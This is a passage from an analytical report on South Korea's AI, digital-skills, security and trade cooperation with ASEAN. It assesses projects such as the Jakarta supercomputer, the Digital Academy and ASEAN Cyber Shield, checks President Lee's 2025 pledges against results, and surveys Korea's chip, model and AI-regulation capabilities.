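It is still small by the standards of that ranking. El Capitan, the American computer at the top of the 2025 lists, was more than 400 times as fast. A team could use the Jakarta facility to adapt an existing model to Khmer or Lao, or to train a small one to read medical scans, but not to build a rival to the leading American and Chinese systems. Digital Today, relaying a statement by two Korean ministries, reported that researchers could train "large-scale" AI models there, which is true only if the term includes models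 much smaller than those systems.

ASEAN describes the facility as a $16 million joint investment by the fund and BRIN. Korean sources put the fund's share at $10 million, so Indonesia seems to have contributed about $6 million in money, buildings or equipment. This makes the supercomputer the closest of the AI projects to a joint venture. KISTI's announcement contains no figures on how the partners will share access, so it is unclear how much of the machine's time will go to Indonesians. It is too early to expect much research from the machine, which has been running for less than six months.

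The opening was slightly later than planned. At the March 2025 launch event, the partners expected full operation in early 2026, according to ASEAN's *Building High Performance Computing (HPC) Infrastructure and HPC Capacity* (2025).

#### The AI Youth Festa

The competition, called AI Youth Festa, is a yearly event for start-ups and young developers. The ASEAN-Korea Cooperation Fund's *Korea-ASEAN AI Development/Startup Competition* describes the event's purpose as giving young entrepreneurs a place to present ideas and meet established firms. If the organisers hold it five times, the budget works out to roughly $440,000 per event.

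NIPA ran the 2025 edition with the ASEAN Secretariat and Cradle Fund, a Malaysian government body that supports start-ups. Three companies won prizes (TechNode Global, 2025). Cradle sponsored some of the more detailed coverage, which therefore needs to be read with care. This includes Vulcan Post's *AI Youth Festa 2025* (2025), which presents the event as evidence of a growing regional AI ecosystem. Three winners are weak evidence of that, and it would be more convincing if companies from the 2025 contest had found customers or investors a year or two later. A fund that pays for the event until 2029 is well placed to check.

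#### The two projects under review

The Plan of Action calls the fifth KADIF project "Korea-ASEAN AI Convergence and Spread". This is almost certainly the "AI Convergence and Diffusion Initiative" that Lee and Ko presented in 2025, since "spread" and "diffusion" can both translate the Korean word *hwaksan*. The plan's other four projects match four of the five on Lee Jang-keun's list, so this one must be the remaining one, which he described as AI solutions for decarbonisation and digital health. Those are probably the priority sectors that Lee and Ko did not name.

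The idea was already part of KADIF by December 2024, under Lee's predecessor, Yoon, and was still waiting for approval when ministers adopted the Plan of Action in July 2025. If Lee's AI Companionship Initiative grew out of it, as seems likely, his offer in Manila was at least partly a project that Yoon's government had already announced, though Lee may intend something much larger.

KADIF may already have about $13.3 million available for the two projects under review, since the three running projects account for $16.69 million, if the fund's $30 million total still stands. Korea may have approved one or both since July 2025 without much publicity. Starting the work on health or carbon emissions would give the AI Companionship Initiative a first project.

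### The Digital Academy

The Korea-ASEAN Digital Academy teaches AI and data skills to computing students and to graduates looking for their first job. It runs from 2024 to 2029 with a budget of $4.5 million, according to the ASEAN-Korea Cooperation Fund. NIPA sets up the courses at an existing institution in each country.

The first academy opened in Vientiane, Laos, on 29 April 2025, and the second in Cikarang, Indonesia, on 5 June. A third opened in Vietnam in June 2026. On 13 July 2026, the Korean science ministry and NIPA opened a fourth at Universiti Teknologi MARA, a large public university in Malaysia (김, 2026, *정부, 말레이시아에 디지털 아카데미 열어*, ZDNet Korea). Each academy adapts its courses to local demand, combines theory with practical training, and helps students find jobs with local companies.

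The published numbers are all plans, and they do not quite agree. The ASEAN-Korea Cooperation Fund's *Korea-ASEAN Digital Academy launched its first academy in Lao PDR* (2025) projected that about 200 students would benefit over the coming year, and the fund used the same figure for Indonesia. A year later, 김 reported a plan to operate for two years in each country and train about 100 specialists a year. The 200 may include people who take short courses, or it may be the total for both years. The Laotian and Indonesian academies had been open for more than a year by the time of 김's report, so NIPA should know how many students finished and how many found work, but no such figures have surfaced.

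Lee Jang-keun wrote in 2024 that all ten countries then in ASEAN would have academies. Four had opened by July 2026. To give the other six two full years before the project ends, NIPA would have to open them all by the end of 2027, which is faster than it has managed so far. Timor-Leste, the eleventh member, joined after Korea drew up the budget. If every academy met the target of 100 graduates a year, the ten would train 2,000 people for about $2,250 each. That would be good value if the graduates go on to work in AI.

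### ASEAN Cyber Shield

ASEAN Cyber Shield, a project to train people in computer security, is older than KADIF and separate from it. The Plan of Action lists it under cyber security, and it is only loosely related to AI, in that countries with poorly protected networks will have trouble using AI safely. The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) runs it. The fund gave it $9.8 million over three years, according to Lim's *Internet Promotion Agency Launches Korea-ASEAN Cooperation Project 'ASEAN Cyber Shield'*. That is nearly as much as Korea's share of the Jakarta supercomputer, over a shorter period.

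Its best-known product is an annual contest in which teams solve security problems. The third contest, held in Busan in November 2025, brought together 40 teams from ten ASEAN countries (VietNamNet, 2025). One division was for university students, and the other was open to everyone. A contest can identify talented people, but the teams that reach Busan were probably already skilled.

Lee and Ko reported $4 million for the second phase of Korea's cyber security programmes. If that covers Cyber Shield, Korea is continuing the work on a smaller scale, although the second phase may be shorter, so yearly funding could have fallen less than the total. The fund also paid for a project that improved the security of the ASEAN Secretariat's computer network. The Secretariat took over the finished system in December 2025 (ASEAN, 2025), which makes it one of the few digital projects with a clear end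 and owner.

### Are the projects too small?

KADIF's $30 million, spread over five years, comes to about four US cents for each of ASEAN's nearly 700 million people. At the 2025 rate, South Korea and ASEAN trade $30 million in about 70 minutes. The 160 computing specialists would average about 15 per member state, and even if all ten academies met their targets, there would be one graduate for every 350,000 people.

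These comparisons are a little unfair, because nobody designed KADIF to transform the regional economy. In a small country, a few dozen trained people can matter a great deal if they end up teaching others or running a ministry's data systems. Still, the existing programmes can train some specialists and give researchers a useful machine, but they can't provide AI services to "everyone", as Lee promised in Manila, without far more money from governments or companies.

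Critics have complained for years that the Korean government divides its aid into too many small pieces. The Asia Business Daily's *Comprehensive Analysis of 4.85 Million Overseas Aid Data* blamed "budget sharing", in which dozens of ministries each take part of the aid budget and spend it on their own projects. The OECD (2024), a group of mostly rich countries that reviews its members' aid programmes, found part of Korea's aid budget spread over 41 departments and institutions besides the main ones. The AI projects partly fit this pattern, since even those under the KADIF name have separate budgets and involve two agencies.

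Lee Jang-keun gives the best reply in his article, where he writes that the fund has gradually turned small, one-off projects into programmes lasting several years. The figures support this. In September 2024 the fund had 31 projects under way with a combined budget of $127.6 million, or about $4.1 million each, eight times the average since 1990. Newly approved projects were worth $40.2 million in 2023, up from $17.4 million the year before. (The annual report calls this a 43 per cent increase, but it is about 130 per cent.) The trend towards fewer and larger projects is a better answer to the complaint about scattered money than to the one about small totals.

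### What auditors have found

There appears to be no independent evaluation of KADIF, the Digital Academy or Cyber Shield. The closest evidence comes from South Korea's state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, which has examined the Korea International Cooperation Agency (KOICA), the government's main agency for aid grants. KOICA does not run the AI projects, and its work goes through different checks, so the findings raise concerns about Korean aid but are weaker evidence about this fund.

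In 2024 the auditors examined 19 completed KOICA projects to supply computer systems to developing countries. Seventeen had seen little use, according to the news report *Korea's foreign aid outlays plagued by poor planning, widespread underuse, audit reveals*, which attributed much of the problem to planning that took too little account of local conditions. In January 2026 the auditors found that KOICA's large projects took 7.3 years on average instead of the planned 5.1, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KOICA Large-Scale ODA Projects Delayed by Average 2.2 Years*. The Jakarta supercomputer project has kept much closer to its schedule.

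The greater risk is that few researchers outside Indonesia will use the machine. Indonesia has invested its own money and has researchers in the same city, so the machine is unlikely to sit idle. But a scientist in Vientiane or Dili needs an account, a fast connection and enough training to run a job remotely. KISTI could report each year how many people outside Indonesia have all three.

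## What became of the promises Lee made to ASEAN in 2025?

South Korea has acted on most of the promises Lee made in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, but a year later it had few results. Its coast guard was offering courses to Southeast Asian officers, and trade negotiators had met twice. A police project against online scams, which Lee presented in Manila as an achievement, will apparently not start in full until 2027. Trade has grown quickly, but the growth began before any of the promised measures could have affected it. The number of travellers has hardly changed.

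Lee wanted 15 million visits a year between Korea and ASEAN, $300 billion in annual trade, and a more active Korean role in fighting transnational crime and improving maritime security, according to Bernama's *South Korean President Lee Concludes Visit To Malaysia*. He also offered to host the 2029 summit. In an article for a Malaysian newspaper on the day of the meeting, he linked the "bold goal" of $300 billion to an upgrade of the free trade agreement, according to the Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jaemyung*.

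Both numbers are Korean targets. Neither appears in the chairman's statement that ASEAN (2025) issued after the summit, although South Korea's justice ministry, 법무부 (2026), later wrote that the target of 15 million visits was agreed at the summit.

| Lee's promise | ASEAN's statement, October 2025 | Begun by November 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police work with ASEANAPOL | Supports work on scams, without naming ASEANAPOL | Meetings and visits, with a launch due in 2027 | None found |
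| Maritime security | Looks forward to "exploring" training | Coast guard courses | None found |
| Better free trade agreement | Talks to start early in 2026 | Two rounds of talks | No agreement yet |
| $300 billion in yearly trade | Not mentioned | Depends mostly on companies | $226.1 billion in 2025 |
| 15 million yearly visits | Not mentioned | Talks with ambassadors | About 11.5 million in 2025 |
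| Special summit in 2029 | Notes Korea's intention | Not yet due | Not yet due |

### The police project

Scam compounds are guarded sites where criminal gangs run online fraud, often using workers they lured with fake job offers and then imprisoned. In 2025 one such offer drew a Korean college student to Cambodia, where the student died under torture. The case caused public outrage in South Korea, according to a Yonhap report carried by Bernama. On 23 October, four days before the Kuala Lumpur summit, the Korean police set up a council on scam compounds with Interpol, ASEANAPOL and eight countries, including Thailand, Laos and the United States (Asia Business Daily, *As Southeast Asia-Driven Scam Crimes Surge, Police Launch Council with Eight Countries*).

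At the summit Lee proposed closer coordination with ASEANAPOL, the body through which the region's police chiefs cooperate. Yi says the resulting project consists of working-group meetings, discussions on rescuing victims, visits to national anti-scam centres, and training, and that the participants are also discussing a database to help them respond to scams. In July 2026 ASEANAPOL's annual conference approved an anti-scam task force whose work also includes study visits to anti-scam centres, according to the Inquirer's *Asean cops OK task force vs online scams* (2026). The task force is probably the project Lee proposed, or part of it.

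It is less clear whether the project is already running. The day after Lee cited it to ASEAN's leaders as an achievement, he attended the East Asia Summit, a wider meeting that includes the United States, China and Russia. There he promised that Korea would launch a Korea-ASEAN project against scam-related crime "from next year", according to a written briefing by the presidential office that appears in *李대통령, EAS서 온라인 스캠·남중국해 규범·미얀마 지원 제시* (김, 2026). Most likely, the meetings and visits Yi describes are preparations, and the main work will begin in 2027. If so, the project will have taken at least 14 months to go from a summit speech to its launch. That would not be slow, since the ASEAN-Korea Cooperation Fund normally takes about a year from application to first payment.

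The presidential office's claim, reported by 장, that this is the first concrete cooperation project between Korean and ASEAN police also needs some qualification. The Korean police had already run a "Korea-ASEAN International Crime Investigation Capacity Building Project", which trained investigators to deal with new types of cybercrime, according to the Asia Business Daily. In November 2024, under Yoon, they held a forum on drugs and fraud with eight ASEAN countries, according to the same newspaper's *National Police Agency Holds 'Korea-ASEAN Security Cooperation' Forum*. The new project may well be the first with ASEANAPOL, or the first to go beyond training and talks.

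No published figures show how many victims the ASEANAPOL project has helped to rescue or how many investigations it has supported. Such figures do exist for Korea's separate arrangement with Cambodia. On the sidelines of the 2025 summit, Lee and the Cambodian prime minister, Hun Manet, agreed that a joint police task force for cases involving Koreans would start work that November (대한민국 대통령실 published Lee's statement). The Star's *Korean official* (2025) reported that the two governments signed the memorandum on the task force within three weeks. The team has since caught 166 suspects and rescued five Koreans from scam centres, according to Bernama.

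In April 2026 the Korean and Cambodian police expanded the team's work to cover drugs and illegal gambling (AKP's *Cambodia, South Korea Police Expand Joint Crackdown on Transnational Crime* (2026)). Korea also plans to spend 18 billion won, about $12 million, on forensic work by the Cambodian police, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Korea Task Force That Cracked Down on Scam Rings Now Targets Drugs*. That is more than Korea's share of the Jakarta supercomputer, and it will all go to the police of one country, where Korean public anger was greatest.

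The Cambodian team's arrests do not show that fewer people are losing money to scams. Korean police describe a "balloon effect", in which gangs move to neighbouring countries after a crackdown, according to the Asia Business Daily's *National Police Agency Strengthens Cooperation with Vietnamese Ministry of Public Security*. *Globalisation Of Scam Centres, ASEAN Police Scaling Up Surveillance To Stem Crime* (Paramasivam, June 2026) reported intelligence warnings that gangs were moving to Laos and Sri Lanka.

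This is a good argument for a regional project, because a task force in Phnom Penh can do little about a compound in Laos. (Sri Lanka would remain a problem, since it is not in ASEAN.) But a regional database's usefulness depends on the information that national police put into it. DW makes the same point about ASEAN's new ten-year plan against transnational crime, which relies on governments to share sensitive financial and police information. Police in the countries with the most compounds would have to contribute, and some may be reluctant.

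### The Maritime Safety Academy

In the 2025 statement, the leaders said only that they looked forward to exploring cooperation through training in maritime law enforcement, search and rescue, and marine environmental protection. Two weeks later Chung Eui-hae, a Korean deputy foreign minister, told Southeast Asian journalists that the Korean Coast Guard planned an academy exclusively for ASEAN partners (The Nation's *South Korea Pledges Digital Economy Support and Enhanced Security for ASEAN* (2025)). By November 2026, according to Yi, the Korea-ASEAN Maritime Safety Academy was offering courses in law enforcement, search and rescue, and pollution response, both in Korea and participating countries.

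The courses match the 2025 wording almost exactly, and Korea went from a vague joint sentence to training within about a year. This is the clearest case of a promise Lee made in Kuala Lumpur becoming a new service that Southeast Asians can already use. The training is still at an early stage, and there are no published figures on how many officers have attended or which countries sent them. The Philippine account of the summit does not settle this either, because Ayeng attributes the news of the coast guard project to Lee.

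There is demand for the training. Speaking in Kuala Lumpur, Marcos called Korea a "valued partner" in advancing ASEAN's maritime priorities (*Intervention by President Ferdinand R. Marcos Jr. at the 26th ASEAN-ROK Summit*, 2025). The Philippine coast guard regularly confronts Chinese ships in disputed waters. Such services often lack ships and fuel as much as skills. Under Yoon, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Republic of Korea's *Korea-ASEAN Solidarity Initiative (KASI)* (2022) included the transfer of decommissioned Korean ships and supplies, along with training against piracy and terrorism. The academy, as Yi describes it, does not include ships, though Korea may still be giving them to individual countries.

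### The free trade talks

Economic ministers from both sides endorsed a scoping paper for the upgrade on 23 October 2025, four days before the leaders agreed to open negotiations. The talks began in June 2026, a few months late, and a second round followed in Singapore from September to October.

Yi reports that the negotiators want the agreement to reflect changes in digital trade and supply chains. Their detailed positions on digital trade do not appear to be public, but there are some clues. The two sides completed a joint study of digital trade before the 2025 summit as a reference for the talks. They already have a platform for exchanging electronic certificates of origin, which exporters need to claim lower tariffs. At her briefing, Chung promised Korean help with common digital regulations, cross-border data flows, and infrastructure for online trade. She also wanted more small businesses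 to sell online, since only a third of those in ASEAN did so. Khaosod English's *South Korea Steps Up Cybercrime Fight, Eyes $300B ASEAN Trade* adds that Seoul hopes to reduce non-tariff barriers, such as product standards and customs paperwork.

Data flows matter most for the AI initiative, because DEFA will set rules only among ASEAN members. Korean and Southeast Asian engineers who build a medical service together will need another legal basis for moving patient data to and from Korea. The upgraded trade agreement could provide at least part of that basis, or it could leave the question to national privacy laws, as many trade agreements do.

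Lee deserves only some of the credit for the talks, because Yoon's government had promised in 2022 to complete the studies they are based on. But Lee's government turned a long technical preparation into a negotiation, when it could easily have delayed for another year.

### Will trade reach $300 billion?

Lee's statement after the 2025 summit, which 대한민국 대통령실 published, gives no year for the $300 billion trade target. He repeated the figure in Manila, and the passages that 문 and Yi quote give no date either. Without a deadline, the target can't be missed, so it is more useful to estimate when trade would reach it at a plausible rate of growth.

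ASEAN counted $208.11 billion in trade with Korea in 2024, up 5.7 per cent from 2023, according to Bernama's *Opening Remarks (AEM's Chair): 22nd AEM-ROK Consultations* (2025). The chairman's statement has slightly higher figures. If trade keeps growing by 5.7 per cent a year, it would take about 6.6 years from 2024 to reach $300 billion (ln(300 ÷ 208.11) ÷ ln(1.057)), and would pass that level in 2031. Reaching it in 2030 would take growth of about 6.3 per cent a year.

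The Vietnamese government's newspaper reported trade of $226.1 billion for 2025. If that figure is comparable with ASEAN's for 2024, trade grew by 8.6 per cent, and the growth needed to meet the 2030 target falls to 5.8 per cent a year.

Korean officials start from a lower number. Chung put trade at $192 billion in 2024, about $16 billion less than ASEAN did. Two sides often count the same trade differently, because importers usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods and exporters do not, and because goods that pass through a port such as Singapore can end up under different countries. The choice of figures makes a difference of two years:

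| Starting point | Yearly growth | Years needed | First calendar year above $300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN figure for 2024, $208.11 billion | 5.7% | 6.6 | 2031 |
| Vietnamese report for 2025, $226.1 billion | 5.7% | 5.1 | 2031 |
| Vietnamese report for 2025, $226.1 billion | 8.6% | 3.4 | 2029 |
| Korean figure for 2024, $192 billion | 5.7% | 8.1 | 2033 |

The full-year trade figure for 2026 will not be available until 2027. The war involving Iran could raise or lower it, since disrupted shipping reduces trade but expensive fuel increases its dollar value.

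Lee's single five-year term ends in June 2030, so 2029 will be the last full year of trade in his presidency. It is also the year of the special summit. To reach $300 billion by then, trade would have to grow by 7.3 per cent a year from its 2025 level. That is possible, since trade grew faster than that in 2025, but one year of growth doesn't show that the pace will last.

The upgraded agreement can't contribute much by that date. If negotiators finish most of the text in 2027, governments will still have to sign and ratify it, and companies will need time to respond. The growth in 2025 came before the talks began, so it wasn't a result of them.

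Even if trade reaches the target, the benefits may be uneven. Vietnam accounted for $86.76 billion of Korea's trade with ASEAN in 2024, according to ASEAN-Korea Centre figures published by Khaosod English. That is about 45 per cent of the total and almost six times Thailand's share. A few more large Korean factories in Vietnam could raise total trade more than doubling trade with Laos or Cambodia would.

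### Fifteen million visits

People made about 11.5 million trips between Korea and ASEAN in 2025, according to South Korea's Ministry of Justice. Koreans made 8.61 million of these and Southeast Asians 2.9 million. The total would have to rise by 30 per cent to reach Lee's target, which has no deadline either.

Travel between South Korea and Southeast Asia does not seem to be rising. Just before the 2025 summit, Lee's national security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, spoke of more than 12 million exchanges a year, the Asia Business Daily reported. The Nation reported 9.64 million Korean travellers and about two million Southeast Asian ones for 2024. If the counts are comparable, more Southeast Asians visited Korea in 2025, but about a million fewer Koreans visited Southeast Asia. The scam cases may have deterred some Koreans, though exchange rates and cheap flights to Japan could explain the fall just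 as well.

If Korean travel stays at its 2025 level, meeting Lee's target would require the number of Southeast Asian visitors to more than double, to about 6.4 million. That depends partly on visas, which the Korean government controls. But the justice ministry began detailed talks on the target with ASEAN's ambassadors in Seoul only on 23 June 2026, eight months after Lee announced it. At that meeting, the ministry also discussed how to reduce illegal stays, a concern that could limit how far it relaxes visa rules. Its immigration chief, Cha Yong-ho, wanted exchanges to extend beyond tourism, study and culture to AI and other advanced technology. Easing visa rules for AI engineers would be a simple way to support Lee's new initiative, and the ministry could do so without ASEAN's consent.

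### How earlier presidents' policies fared

Lee is the third South Korean president in a row with his own policy towards ASEAN. Moon Jae-in, president from 2017 to 2022, had the New Southern Policy, which gave Southeast Asia and India a larger place in Korean diplomacy. Yoon dropped that name and announced the Korea-ASEAN Solidarity Initiative in 2022. Lee's foreign ministry has returned to Moon's ideas, and Chung called the new approach a "throwback" whose "philosophical groundwork is basically the same".

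Korea's funding and projects for ASEAN have changed much less than the names of its initiatives. Both Moon and Yoon increased Korea's contribution to the ASEAN-Korea Cooperation Fund. Yoon's 2022 plan also included ASEAN Cyber Shield, $19 million for reducing methane emissions, $11 million for cleaner air, and a flagship project on AI and shared data, which became KADIF. In October 2025, after Yoon had left office, ASEAN's leaders thanked Korea for the methane and clean-air projects and encouraged it to keep supporting Cyber Shield. Their 2025 statement did not mention Yoon's Solidarity Initiative, launched in 2022, by name.

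Meetings lapse more easily than projects. Moon held the first summit with the five countries along the Mekong river in 2019. By late 2022 high-level meetings had lapsed, and Yoon's government was promising to "explore ways to resume" them. Lee attended a Korea-Mekong summit in Manila on 16 November 2026, a few hours after proposing the AI Companionship Initiative. If the initiative follows the same pattern, its name will probably disappear after June 2030, and only the projects that have a budget by then will remain.

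## What can South Korea supply in AI, and what does it gain?

South Korean companies work at every layer of AI, so Seoul's claim to "full-stack" capabilities is literally true, but the companies lead the world only in memory chips. Korean data centres and language models run mostly on processors from the American company Nvidia, and in Southeast Asia Korean firms have built far more factories than AI services.

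| Layer | What Korea makes | What it buys | Examples in Southeast Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | Two-thirds of the world's DRAM, by revenue | Some chipmaking machines | Packaging and testing in Vietnam |
| AI processors | Home-designed chips, in small numbers | Nvidia processors | No large sale found |
| Data centres | Buildings, cooling, memory | Nvidia processors | LG CNS project in Jakarta |
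| Language models | Several large models | Nvidia processors for training | Naver's work on a Thai model |
| Applications | Factory robots, public services | Varies | Hyundai's plant in Singapore |

### Memory chips

Samsung and SK hynix together earned 66.5 per cent of the world's revenue from DRAM, the working memory of computers, in the third quarter of 2026. The American company Micron earned 20.6 per cent, according to TrendForce figures in 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. The Korean lead is larger in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly. SK hynix had 50 per cent of that market in the second quarter and Samsung had 33 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research figures in 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*.

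Nvidia's next generation of AI processors, Vera Rubin, uses Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 3분기 영업익 180조 넘나…메모리 호황에 실적 질주*. So an American company that builds a data centre in Malaysia will probably use Korean memory in it, whether or not Seoul has an AI programme for ASEAN.

This makes memory awkward for Lee to offer. The chips belong to private companies, which have no trouble selling them. SK hynix alone made $62.8 billion in operating profit in the third quarter, according to Nam (2026), *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. That is about 270 times what the ASEAN-Korea Cooperation Fund has provided since 1990.

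### Processors

Korea is much weaker in the processors that do the calculating. Two Korean start-ups, FuriosaAI and Rebellions, design chips for running trained AI models. FuriosaAI's main chip, RNGD, uses SK hynix memory, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. Rebellions uses Samsung's factories.

Samsung's contract chipmaking business probably lost about 1 trillion won ($750 million) in the third quarter, according to brokers' estimates in 권's report. Samsung made a profit of about 110 trillion won on memory but 107 trillion overall, according to the headline of 고 (2026), *메모리 홀로 110조···삼성전자 107조 영업익의 그림자*, so its other businesses must have lost money on balance.

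Korea relies on Nvidia for most of its computing power. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 processors to the Korean government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver, the country's largest internet company.

Korean processors could still be useful in Southeast Asia. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays can use a model that has already been trained, and FuriosaAI and Rebellions built their chips to run such models cheaply. But most AI developers write their software for Nvidia's processors, so a ministry that chose Korean ones would also need engineers to adapt its programs and keep them working. Korea could offer the chips and this support as a package. Without the support, the Korean chips may cost more overall than Nvidia's, despite their lower purchase price.

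### Data centres

On 29 June 2026 the Korean government announced three "mega-projects" in chips, data centres and physical AI (AI that controls robots, vehicles and other machines), as reported in Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Hàn Quốc công bố 3 siêu dự án* (2026). The plans include a $576 billion cluster in the southwest for designing and making AI chips and housing data centres, according to Teo (2026), *South Korea's chip cluster strategy to stay ahead in AI race*.

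Seoul also wants to sell such systems abroad. *South Korea links physical AI, AI-RAN and data centers in export strategy* (Li, 2026) describes a plan to combine Korean chips, factory AI, very large data centres and AI-RAN (mobile networks whose equipment can also run AI) into a new category of exports. The plan resembles the "K-AI package" for developing countries that 오 reported the same month.

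At least one South Korean company has already won AI business in the region. In August 2025 LG CNS, the LG group's computer services company, announced a contract worth about 100 billion won to build an AI data centre in Jakarta. The customer is a joint venture between the Indonesian conglomerate Sinar Mas and a Korean investment firm, so some of the money is Korean. The first phase was due by the end of 2026.

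A data centre built abroad by a Korean company would probably still contain Nvidia processors. South Korea's largest business groups are strengthening their ties with Nvidia, which made a series of deals in Seoul in June 2026. Experts cited in *Dream factory* (Park, 2026) warned against too much optimism about the deals. A Korean builder may offer Southeast Asian buyers better financing or service, but those buyers would still depend on American chips.

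### Language models

In 2025 the Korean government launched a competition to develop Korean foundation models, large general-purpose systems that developers adapt to many tasks, that could rival the leading American and Chinese ones. Of the five original teams, those led by Naver Cloud and NC AI were eliminated in January 2026. The start-up Motif Technologies then joined, but the science ministry eliminated it in August, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry will choose two winners early in 2027, according to 박 (2026), *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*.

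The ministry dropped Motif 3 from its competition, although it was the best model by the most widely used independent measure. It scored 47 on that measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability. This ranked it tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. The other three models in the competition scored between 31 and 47. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the competition's 100 points, with 35 for expert reviews and 25 for users' ratings, and the ministry found Motif 3 less usable than the others. Dropping it is a defensible choice for a government that wants people to use the result.

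The leading American models are well ahead of Korea's. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in "Claude Fable 5.2 (max)", gave Anthropic's best public model a score of 65. Using the same firm's scores, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, was only about three months behind the best closed models. Comparing Motif's August score with Anthropic's November score is a little unfair to Korea, since Korean models may have improved in between.

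Korea's second vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, called the country "one of the world's three leading AI powers after the U.S. and China" when he announced the August results. The ranking supports third place for Korea's models, but they are far behind the American and Chinese ones.

Third place may be good enough for many public services. In Vientiane or Phnom Penh, it matters more whether a model handles Lao or Khmer well and whether the government can afford to run it. *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026) reports that Upstage plans to add more Asian languages, but not which ones. It also reports that SK Telecom's latest model, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, these fill 688 gigabytes, so it takes at least four of Nvidia's B200 processors just to hold them. A smaller version would suit most Southeast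 Asian ministries better.

Naver has one of the clearer records in the region, although its team was among the first to leave the competition. In May 2025 it agreed to develop a Thai-language model with Siam AI Cloud, a Thai company that rents out Nvidia processors. If Lee's AI Companionship Initiative works only with the competition's winners, it will exclude Naver, which already has a partner in Thailand.

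### Applications

Korea's best case for selling AI applications is in manufacturing, because its companies know both factory work and the software. In 2023, Hyundai opened a car plant in Singapore where robots do much of the assembly and inspection. The plant is small, and Hyundai built it partly to test methods for use elsewhere, but Southeast Asian officials can visit it to see what they would be buying.

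Some ASEAN countries are interested. Indonesia's ambassador in Seoul, Cecep Herawan, told a forum on 11 November 2026 that Korea and ASEAN should combine Korea's strengths in chips, robotics and smart manufacturing with ASEAN's factories and large population. He wanted specific joint projects, according to 이현미 (2026), *韓·아세안, 피지컬 AI 활용 산업협력 확대해야*.

Public services are harder to export because they depend on language, law and local records. Many Korean towns, for example, use Naver's CareCall, which calls elderly people who live alone and alerts local officials if something seems wrong. Thailand is ageing quickly and might want something similar, but Naver would need a system that understands elderly Thai speakers, and Thai officials would need enough staff to follow up on the calls.

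### Safe use and the AI Basic Act

The Korean foreign ministry included the safe use of AI in its outline of the initiative. Korea has recent experience to share, because its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The act promotes the industry as well as regulating it, and its main duties fall on companies:

- They must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, and label what it produces. Realistic fakes need a label that people can clearly notice.
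- Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights, must manage its risks, explain its results where technically possible, keep records and have people supervise it. The category covers fields such as health care, drinking water, hiring and loans.
- Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report to the science ministry.

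The act exempts AI used only for defence or national security. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $23,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Korean models may not reach the threshold for the strictest safety duties. Lee Gyu-lee reported that the government planned to provide about 1,000 B200 processors in the second half of 2026. Each can do roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision commonly used in training. At 40 per cent efficiency, 1,000 of them running for six months (1.58 × 10⁷ seconds) would do about 1.4 × 10²⁵ calculations, a seventh of the threshold. The companies have other processors, so some may exceed it, but the rule will mostly affect American and Chinese developers.

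ASEAN governments could borrow the practical parts of the act, such as the guidance on which uses count as high-impact. The act has been in force for less than 11 months, without fines, so Korea has little evidence yet that it prevents harm. Korea can share what it learned from drafting the act and what companies found difficult, which may be more useful to officials writing their own rules than a finished model to copy.

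Korea could also offer to test AI models. Its AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute, has tested models jointly with Singapore's counterpart through an international network of such bodies. It could, for instance, test a Khmer-language medical chatbot before Cambodia's health ministry bought it.

If the chatbot were Korean, the South Korean government would have a conflict of interest, because it would be both promoting the product and judging its safety. Running the tests with Cambodian experts and publishing the results would reduce the problem.

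### What Korea gains

Seoul is fairly open about its commercial aims. The government's preview of Lee's trip lists AI and supply chains together in its headline, *President Lee to tout AI, supply chain ties at ASEAN, APEC events* (Yoon Sojung, 2026).

Vietnam is the most important ASEAN market for Korean chips. It bought $24.6 billion of them in 2025, more than 14 per cent of Korea's chip exports and nearly five times as much as Malaysia. The figures come from a report by the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade (KIET), a state think tank, which Tuoi Tre News summarised in *Vietnam emerges as S.Korean chip hub as exports hit $24.6bn* (2026).

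Many of these chips later leave Vietnam. Some factories there package and test unfinished chips, and others put chips into phones and computers. Korean companies in Vietnam exported $14.3 billion of chips in 2025, almost ten times as much as in 2019, and $43.7 billion of wireless equipment. So the $24.6 billion mainly reflects Vietnam's role in Korean manufacturing and is a poor measure of Vietnamese demand for AI.

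Better AI skills in Vietnam would help those factories. KIET recommends joint research, training and exchanges that meet companies' needs. It also wants cooperation to extend to chip design, materials, equipment and the manufacture of less advanced chips. Korean companies also have large plants in Indonesia, including Hyundai's car factory near Jakarta and a battery factory it shares with LG. The two sides' interests could diverge there, since robots that raise a Korean company's profits may also reduce the number of jobs its investment creates for Indonesians.

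South Korea also wants skilled workers. Its birth rate is among the lowest in the world, and its universities are running short of students. Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam, RoK drive semiconductor, AI training collaboration* (2026) describes how Hoseo University is becoming a training centre for chips and AI and looking for Vietnamese partners. These partnerships would help Hoseo fill places and give Vietnamese students an education they might not find at home.

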